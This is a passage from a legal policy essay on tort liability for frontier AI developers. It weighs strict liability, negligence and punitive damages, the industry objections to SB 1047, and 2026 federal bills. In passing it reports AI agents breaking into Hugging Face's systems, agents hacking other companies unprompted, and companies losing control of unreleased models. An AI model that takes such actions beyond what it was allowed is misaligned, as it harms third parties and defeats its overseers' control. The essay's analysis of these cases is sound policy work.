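4. It divides the $1 billion among the deceived patients. One with $1 million of injuries has suffered a fiftieth of the harm from deception, so she receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of her $1 million in compensation. A patient who received a wrong dose gets compensation only.

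Weil's formula for a plaintiff's punitive award is S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA). N is the expected uninsurable harm, CP is the plaintiff's compensation, and CT is the total expected compensable harm. EP measures how far the uninsurable risk falls when the developer reduces the plaintiff's kind of injury, and EA is the average of that measure across all compensable harms. For the deceived patient, N is $1 billion, CP/CT is 1/100, EP is 1 and EA is 0.5, so the award is $20 million.

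The third step contains Weil's most important condition. Without it, a developer could reduce its bill by fixing small, visible faults and leaving the dangerous one alone. Under the formula, better arithmetic would save the developer some compensation but none of the $1 billion. Reducing the risk of catastrophe would lower the punitive damages even if the patients were no safer. Weil acknowledges that a developer could still escape punitive damages by eliminating every compensable harm, because there would then be no case in which a court could award them.

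Estimating N would be very difficult. Weil suggests that evaluators test whether a model could cause each of several catastrophes and how likely it would be to do so, then add up the expected losses. Jurors would choose between rival experts' figures. He argues that the estimates need not be accurate in every case, as long as they are not consistently too high or too low.

The legal obstacles are at least as serious. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and have no precedent for basing them on harm that did not happen. The Constitution also limits the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be valid, and the ratio in the deceived patient's case would be 20 to 1. Weil thinks a statute that warned developers in advance might satisfy the Constitution. But he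 admits that when legislatures change tort law, they almost always make it harder to sue.

### Whether releasing a model can be negligent

Economists often favour strict liability because it affects how much people do something as well as how carefully they do it. A truck driver who takes a long, scenic route to the grocery store endangers more pedestrians than he needs to, but hardly any judge would let a jury call that negligent. If he had to pay for every injury he caused, he would have to weigh the view against the risk. Weil makes the same point about AI. Courts consider whether a driver was speeding or texting, but not whether she needed such a heavy car, and he expects them to examine a developer's precautions without asking whether it should have released the model at all.

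Ramakrishnan thinks this is a mistake about the law. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a case about the weight-loss drug Redux, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is "too harmful to be used by anyone". The company would have to keep the drug off the market, even if it improved the warning. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a cricket ball flew out of a ground and hit a woman in the road. Lord Reid wrote that if cricket could not be played somewhere without creating a substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all".

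The two cases show that going ahead with an activity can itself be negligent, but they would help someone suing an AI developer less than Ramakrishnan implies. The cricket club won because balls were so seldom hit out of the ground that the risk was tiny. A model that helps millions of people is not too harmful for anyone to use, so a court would have to extend *Lance* to products that benefit their users but endanger others. SB 1047 would have settled the point for the models it covered by prohibiting release if an unreasonable risk remained.

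Ramakrishnan accepts that judges sometimes dismiss claims of this kind without letting a jury decide. He doubts they would do so for AI, since society tolerates driving for pleasure but not releasing a model that has a significant chance of behaving dangerously. He also found no case in which an AI developer had argued that its model's behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers have instead said they took reasonable precautions. The absence of that argument is weak evidence, because the existing suits mostly concern chatbots and a defendant that can still claim to have been careful doesn't need the more provocative argument.

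Ramakrishnan and Weil would disagree about a justified release that goes wrong, even if Ramakrishnan is right about the law. Suppose a developer correctly judges that a model's benefits far outweigh a one-in-a-million risk of disaster, and the disaster happens. The developer owes nothing under negligence. Ramakrishnan can accept that because the model has benefits that the developer doesn't capture, whereas Weil wants the developer to have paid for the risk.

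### Whether the missing precaution would have helped

Even when a developer was plainly careless, the plaintiff must show that the carelessness caused the injury. If a company skipped a safety test and its model then gave someone dangerous advice, the plaintiff has to prove that the test would have revealed the problem and that the company would have acted on the result. Weil argues that this will often be impossible because nobody can trace why a model did what it did. Under strict liability, the plaintiff would have to prove only that the model caused the harm.

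Ramakrishnan replies that courts relax this requirement when it would defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. His main example is *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which a woman developed a fatal lung disease after a naval hospital told her to take twice the maximum dose of a drug. Her husband could not easily prove that the excess, rather than the drug itself, had caused the disease. Judge Guido Calabresi ruled that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and such an accident then happens, a court or jury may infer that the negligence caused it. An earlier court went further in *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), where a ship's captain had refused to turn back for a missing sailor last seen more than five hours earlier. The shipowner had to pay full damages, although nobody could show that a search would have saved the sailor.

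This is a good answer where a developer omitted a precaution known to work. If it switched off a filter that blocks most requests for help with pathogens, and a user then made a pathogen with the model's help, *Zuchowicz* would support the inference that the missing filter mattered. The case is much less useful for Weil's unpredictable failures, because skipping a test does not make an accident more likely if the test could not have detected the problem.

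Strict liability also leaves the difficult causation question of whether a particular model was involved. A developer that offers a model through its own service can keep records of what users do with it, whereas nobody may be able to tell which openly released model a hacker used. Any form of liability therefore gives developers some reason to release models openly, which is less traceable and often more dangerous. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence partly corrects this, because a jury could treat a needlessly risky release as careless. Under strict liability, a developer that nobody can connect to the harm would not be held liable.

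### When the harm exceeds the developer's assets

A company cannot lose more than it has, so if it is worth less than $1 trillion, a disaster costing $5 trillion is no worse for it than one costing $1 trillion. Strict liability therefore gives it no reason to prefer the smaller disaster. Under negligence, it might avoid liability altogether by taking more care. Ramakrishnan adds that this chance to avoid liability gives a company's lawyers a strong argument for following best practice, which they would lose under strict liability.

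He illustrates the point with a developer that has $5 billion and whose model could cause $200 billion of harm. It can choose between three sets of precautions, which he calls basic, advanced and comprehensive. Ramakrishnan gives their costs and the risks that remain, but does not work out the totals. The last two columns of this table are calculated from his figures:

| Precautions | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected total cost to society | Expected total cost to the developer under strict liability |
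|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2,010m | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1,050m | $75m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $400m | $205m |

The comprehensive precautions are best for society, but under strict liability the developer would choose the basic ones, because it counts only the $5 billion it could lose. TechNet's objection is largely right about such a company.

Ramakrishnan writes that negligence would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt either the advanced or the comprehensive precautions. On his own figures, this is true only of the advanced ones. If a court accepted them as reasonable, the developer would pay $50 million and owe nothing more, which is less than the $60 million it could expect to lose in total with the basic precautions. The comprehensive precautions would cost $200 million, so the developer would do better with the basic ones even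 if the comprehensive ones removed all liability.

A court that applied the Hand formula correctly would find even the advanced precautions inadequate, because moving from them to comprehensive precautions costs $150 million and prevents $800 million of expected harm. The advanced precautions would then not protect the developer from liability, so it would return to the basic ones. Negligence improves matters here only if the developer expects the court to be fairly lenient. If a court would certainly condemn the basic precautions, the developer would choose the advanced ones only if it saw a better than 60 per cent chance that the court would excuse them.

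In this example, the amount a developer stands to lose matters more than the choice of rule. Under strict liability, a developer would choose the advanced precautions if it stood to lose more than $8 billion, and the comprehensive ones if it stood to lose more than $37.5 billion. If it could pay the whole $200 billion, its expected costs would equal society's. The largest developers have far more than $5 billion, but a bigger potential disaster would also justify precautions costing much more than $200 million.

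With a $10 billion insurance policy, the developer in the example would choose the advanced precautions, as long as the insurer monitored the developer's conduct and set the premium accordingly. This would match the best result available under negligence without requiring a court to decide which precautions were reasonable. Getting the developer to choose the comprehensive precautions would require over three times as much cover. The Future of Life Institute's summary of its model bill mentions no insurance requirement, although the bill would apply strict liability to the disasters most likely to bankrupt a developer.

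A proposal on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2025) would make frontier developers jointly cover damages that a bankrupt competitor could not pay, with riskier companies contributing more. Victims would be better off, but a company that went bankrupt would still lose only its own assets, so it would take better precautions only if its competitors pressured it to.

Punitive damages could work even without a larger insurance market. With basic precautions, the developer has a 1 per cent chance of causing $195 billion of harm beyond what its assets could cover, which leaves $1.95 billion of expected harm unpaid. If a smaller, related accident were certain to happen first, a court could charge the developer the $1.95 billion then, when it could afford to pay. Its expected costs would again equal society's, and it would choose the comprehensive precautions. But if the smaller accident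 had only a 1 in 100 chance of happening, the award would have to be a hundred times larger to have the same effect. The developer could not pay that much, so it would go back to the basic precautions.

Weil concedes that his scheme would work poorly if developers expected few such warnings. In that case, he relies on compulsory insurance to make them cautious. This again depends on insurers offering far more than $10 billion of cover.

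## Objections to letting courts set the standard, and the replies

Ramakrishnan and Weil disagree about which legal rule to apply, but both want courts to hold developers liable for at least some of the severe harm their models cause. Many opponents of SB 1047 opposed such liability. Some thought the law should pursue whoever misuses a model, and others did not trust juries to judge frontier engineering.

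### Liability for other people's misuse

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain and Coursera, argued in his newsletter *The Batch* in June 2024 that SB 1047 regulated a technology when it should have regulated applications. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can drive a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If motor manufacturers were liable for the bombs, they would close down or make motors too weak to be useful. Ng concluded that the law should deal with whoever turns a model into something harmful.

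Products liability has a similar rule. Under section 5 of the Restatement's volume on the subject, the maker of a sound component is liable for a defective finished product only if it helped substantially to integrate the component into the design. But this rule protects a frontier developer only when another company builds the product. Someone who asks ChatGPT for help with a pathogen is using OpenAI's own application, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI. Under Ng's distinction, courts could hold the developer liable in both cases. The distinction protects developers mainly when they license a model to another business or publish its weights.

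The motor comparison also leaves out a developer's ability to refuse dangerous requests, a point Anthropic made about laptops. If only the criminal is liable, the victims of a terrorist attack will usually recover almost nothing.

Courts have sometimes required defendants to guard carefully against other people's crimes. *United States v. Stevens* arose after Robert Stevens, a photo editor at a Florida tabloid publisher, died in October 2001 from inhaling anthrax that someone had sent through the post. His widow alleged that the anthrax came from an army laboratory with poor security. The government argued that it had no duty to control a stranger, but the Florida Supreme Court reasoned that a laboratory handling such material itself creates the risk. The court did not decide whether the laboratory had been careless, and the government later settled for $2.5 million.

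Courts have been much less willing to impose such duties for ordinary goods. A carmaker does not have to compensate the victims of a robber who used its car to get away. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that handgun manufacturers did not owe people shot by criminals a duty to market their guns carefully. The judges worried about almost limitless liability, and the plaintiffs had not shown that better marketing would have kept guns from the shooters. Congress has since barred most such suits.

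The seller's knowledge can change the result. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), the Florida Supreme Court held that a shop could be liable for selling a rifle to an obviously drunk man who then shot his former girlfriend. A developer whose user has described a planned attack is more like that shop than like Beretta.

A frontier model does not clearly belong to either group of cases, since the same model may help millions of people with homework and one person with a pathogen. A developer that runs the model on its own computers has a better chance of telling these users apart. A developer that publishes the weights gives up that chance, so the plaintiff would have to argue that publishing the weights was careless. American courts have settled very little of this. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security says in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland,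 2026) that it remains unclear whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for their instructions.

### Vagueness and hindsight

People who accept that developers should sometimes pay damages may still not want juries to decide when. Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in the White House in 2025, thinks judges and juries should not make such technical decisions. He expects lawyers to stretch definitions of catastrophic harm to cover ordinary accidents, and he doubts the evidence shows that liability makes companies safer. Meta complained in its June 2024 letter opposing SB 1047 that the bill relied on standards that did not exist.

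There is good evidence that hindsight affects these judgements. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About three-quarters thought the risk too small to justify it. Another group learned that the city had declined the precaution and a flood had followed, and most found the city negligent. Telling people to guard against hindsight did not help. After an AI disaster, a jury could easily decide that one more test had obviously been worthwhile.

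A developer that fears this kind of mistake may spend too much on precautions. Suppose it has taken reasonable care, which leaves $10 million of expected harm, but it sees a 20 per cent chance that a jury would wrongly find it negligent. Its expected damages are then $2 million. Another $1 million of testing would prevent only $300,000 of harm but might reduce the chance of a wrong verdict to 5 per cent. The developer's expected damages would fall to about $485,000, so it would pay for the testing even though it costs much more than the harm it prevents.

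The usual reply to the objection that courts lack technical expertise is that they already apply the same standard to drug companies, engineers and chemical manufacturers. Judges screen expert witnesses, and juries hear evidence about what other companies do. *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) concerned two tugboats whose barges sank in a gale. Working radios would have warned the crews, and Learned Hand held the tugs' owner responsible even though few tug owners supplied them. He needed no special expertise to see that a cheap radio was worth having. It would be considerably harder to decide whether a particular evaluation would have detected deception in a model.

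In malpractice cases, courts are more cautious and mostly let the customs of the medical profession define reasonable care. Ball has suggested something similar for AI, in which complying with industry standards would protect a company from liability. Current law does not guarantee that protection, which seems right as long as a handful of likely defendants would be writing the standards. The case for guaranteeing it would be stronger if a public body had approved the standards.

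Published protocols are more useful against hindsight bias. A company that wrote down its tests and release conditions before an accident gives the jury something to judge besides the accident. This works only if the document is specific, and a company worried about lawsuits may prefer to promise very little. Eastland reports that few precedents yet establish how careful an AI company must be. Settlements such as Character.AI's do not set precedents.

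Removing liability would also leave injured bystanders to bear the losses caused by a developer's carelessness, although the developer could have prevented the harm much more easily. A contract between the developer and its customer will not normally compensate anyone else, and Ball accepts that contracts do not solve the problem of catastrophic harm. Litigation is expensive for both sides, but that is a better reason to make procedures cheaper than to leave injured people without a claim.

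### Open models, start-ups and federal law

In their 2024 letters, the companies focused more on how a duty would affect the industry. Meta argued that SB 1047 would discourage the release of open models, because a developer could not control what others did with them. Jaikumar Ramaswamy, chief legal officer of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that arbitrary and shifting thresholds would burden start-ups. In August, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. He wanted the federal government to set the rules, particularly because frontier AI affects national security.

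Wiener had a good answer about start-ups, since hardly any could afford to train a model that cost $100 million. He also accused opponents of frightening founders with the false claim that they could go to prison for failing to predict how someone would misuse their models. The bill covered developers that did business in California wherever they had their headquarters, so moving to Texas would not have exempted them. He agreed that Congress should ideally act, but noted that it had not.

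His answer on open models was less complete. The bill's shutdown requirement did not cover copies outside the developer's control, and substantial fine-tuning could make someone else responsible. But a developer would still have owed reasonable care when publishing weights, which might have meant withholding a dangerous model if users could cheaply remove its safeguards.

That possibility does not amount to a ban. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US Commerce Department agency, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended monitoring the risks. A developer could have cited that finding to defend a release that summer, but it would help much less in defending the release of a later model if the evidence of danger were stronger by then.

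Campaigners have also tried to protect businesses that build on other companies' models. The Future of Life Institute's model legislation (2026) would exempt universities, integrators and end users, and void contracts that required them to cover a frontier developer's liability. A developer could still withhold an open model, leaving start-ups without access to it.

The industry letters relied mostly on predictions, but some evidence from other industries supports them. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, 2022) studied what happened after a manufacturer of jaw implants went bankrupt and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied one of the materials. DuPont won most of the cases but spent heavily on its defence, and large suppliers became reluctant to sell to implant makers. Patenting of implants fell sharply relative to patenting of other medical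 devices. In 1998, Congress passed a law protecting the suppliers.

The DuPont case is better evidence for Ng's objection than his motor example, because DuPont sold a general-purpose material that other people turned into implants. But implants were a tiny part of DuPont's business, so it lost little by leaving the market. A frontier developer could not give up its main product so easily, though it might well stop publishing weights, which bring in little money directly.

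By contrast, an older study, W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore's *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), found that higher liability costs generally went with more product research, except where the costs were very high. Frontier developers are spending hundreds of billions of dollars even though ordinary negligence law already applies to them. This is only weak evidence that the duty is harmless, because none of them has yet paid for a catastrophe. SB 53 cannot settle the question either, because it imposes no duty of care.

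In 2024, much of the industry treated liability as a threat to AI development, but by late 2026 the administration was offering it as the alternative to regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, now argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, quotes Bessent telling Congress that safety requires that "creators are liable for what they build and generate".

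### Whether liability discourages the search for risks

Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, a problem that better-trained juries would not solve. Society depends on developers for much of this work because they have the models and the people who understand them. He therefore calls liability on its own "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse".

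A hypothetical case illustrates the incentive. A developer can spend $5 million on a test that has a 20 per cent chance of finding a dangerous flaw. If the test finds one, the developer will spend $100 million to fix it. A flaw left in the model will cause $400 million of harm.

Testing and fixing the model therefore costs $25 million on average and prevents $80 million of expected harm. But if the developer skips the test, victims must prove that it should have tested. If they would succeed only a quarter of the time, the developer expects to pay $20 million in damages, which is less than the $25 million it would spend on testing and fixing.

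Negligence law can treat a failure to investigate as a breach, so a higher chance of proof would solve this case. Strict liability would also solve it if the developer could pay, because the developer would face the full $80 million. Neither rule gives the developer much reason to tell outsiders what it has found. A document about a known risk can help a plaintiff prove causation, and a decision to accept the risk can lead to punitive damages.

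A developer that carefully estimates the chance of a disaster and releases a model anyway may look worse to a jury than one that never made an estimate. In experiments with mock jurors, Viscusi (2000), *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?*, found that people tended to punish a company for weighing the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save, which is close to the comparison the Hand formula requires.

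Rules in other fields reduce this problem. Federal courts do not let plaintiffs use a company's later safety improvements to prove that it was negligent, since companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. Congress has also barred the use of National Transportation Safety Board accident reports in damages suits. Similar protection for AI incident reports would make disclosure less risky, but it would take useful evidence away from victims. Legislators could protect the official report while leaving the underlying company records available.

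Governments can also threaten companies that keep quiet. In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed an incident, a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force warned developers that it would not tolerate delayed notification. Eastland notes that the group did not specify the consequences. The month before, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups had complained to Senate leaders that companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models. They asked for mandatory independent audits and for safety standards set by the government, not the companies.

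The problem gets worse when a developer is close to insolvency. If existing claims already exceed its assets, another disaster costs its shareholders nothing, while a risky but successful release might save the company. Lawsuits cannot discourage that gamble, but an inspector with the power to stop the release could.

Ramakrishnan has changed his emphasis. In a September 2024 Wall Street Journal article, he favoured tort law over command-and-control rules, under which officials dictate specific precautions. In 2026 he still defends negligence as the main rule for lawsuits, but he calls prior regulation "urgently required". He wants government bodies or neutral experts to make sure developers investigate and reduce risks properly. The two positions are compatible if those bodies or experts can demand good evidence without prescribing every test, though he now trusts lawsuits much less.

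Weil has argued that tort law should be the centrepiece of AI governance. Liability lets the government make developers pay for risk without first knowing which precautions work. But he would also make developers buy insurance, with a regulator setting the cover, which is a form of regulation in advance of harm. Weil and Ramakrishnan still differ on what should make a developer cautious when its lawyers don't expect a lawsuit. Weil relies on the price an insurer charges, whereas Ramakrishnan wants an outsider to examine the work. An insurer would also have to examine the work to know what to charge.

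### Three federal answers

The proposals in Congress divide this work between officials and courts differently. In September 2026, Senate majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block some unsafe models, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps.

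This proposal borrows the language of negligence but gives much of the enforcement to an official, who could act before anyone was hurt. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills on 4 December, and the negotiators' bill was not among them.

The plan would also override state AI laws, and the wording of that provision could matter more to victims than the new duty. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on additional state "requirements" for medical devices covered tort duties, so a patient could not sue over the design of a federally approved catheter. Congress had written no such ban for prescription drugs, and the Court allowed a patient's claim in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Depending on its wording, a federal AI law could replace statutes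 like SB 53 and still allow negligence suits, or it could end many of those suits too.

Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would instead rely on courts. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported that the bill was released as a draft in October, and it had not become law by early December. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when AI agents cause harm, and Stanciuc reports that a developer would be responsible even if it had taken reasonable care. That is closer to Weil's position than to Ramakrishnan's. Federal liability rules ordinarily leave state tort law in place unless the two conflict or Congress says otherwise, so the effect on state claims would depend on the final text.

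The draft addresses a gap in the main federal hacking law, which requires proof of intent. Intent is difficult to establish when an agent acts on its own. Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed a narrower bill that would keep an element of fault by making developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities.

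The SAFE AI Act from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer would combine regulation with liability. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and Commerce Department evaluators would work inside the companies, testing models before internal or external use. The commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. According to Hashim and colleagues, developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. As described, that rule would cover an agent that broke into another company's systems unprompted, but not a terrorist's deliberate misuse of a model.

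The evaluators would address Ramakrishnan's worry about investigation more directly than any liability rule, because a developer could not avoid learning of a risk simply by declining to test for it. States could go further, since Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). In early December it was still a discussion draft, and Maloy was its only Republican backer. The secretary's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months. Until then, an injured person would still depend largely on state negligence law.
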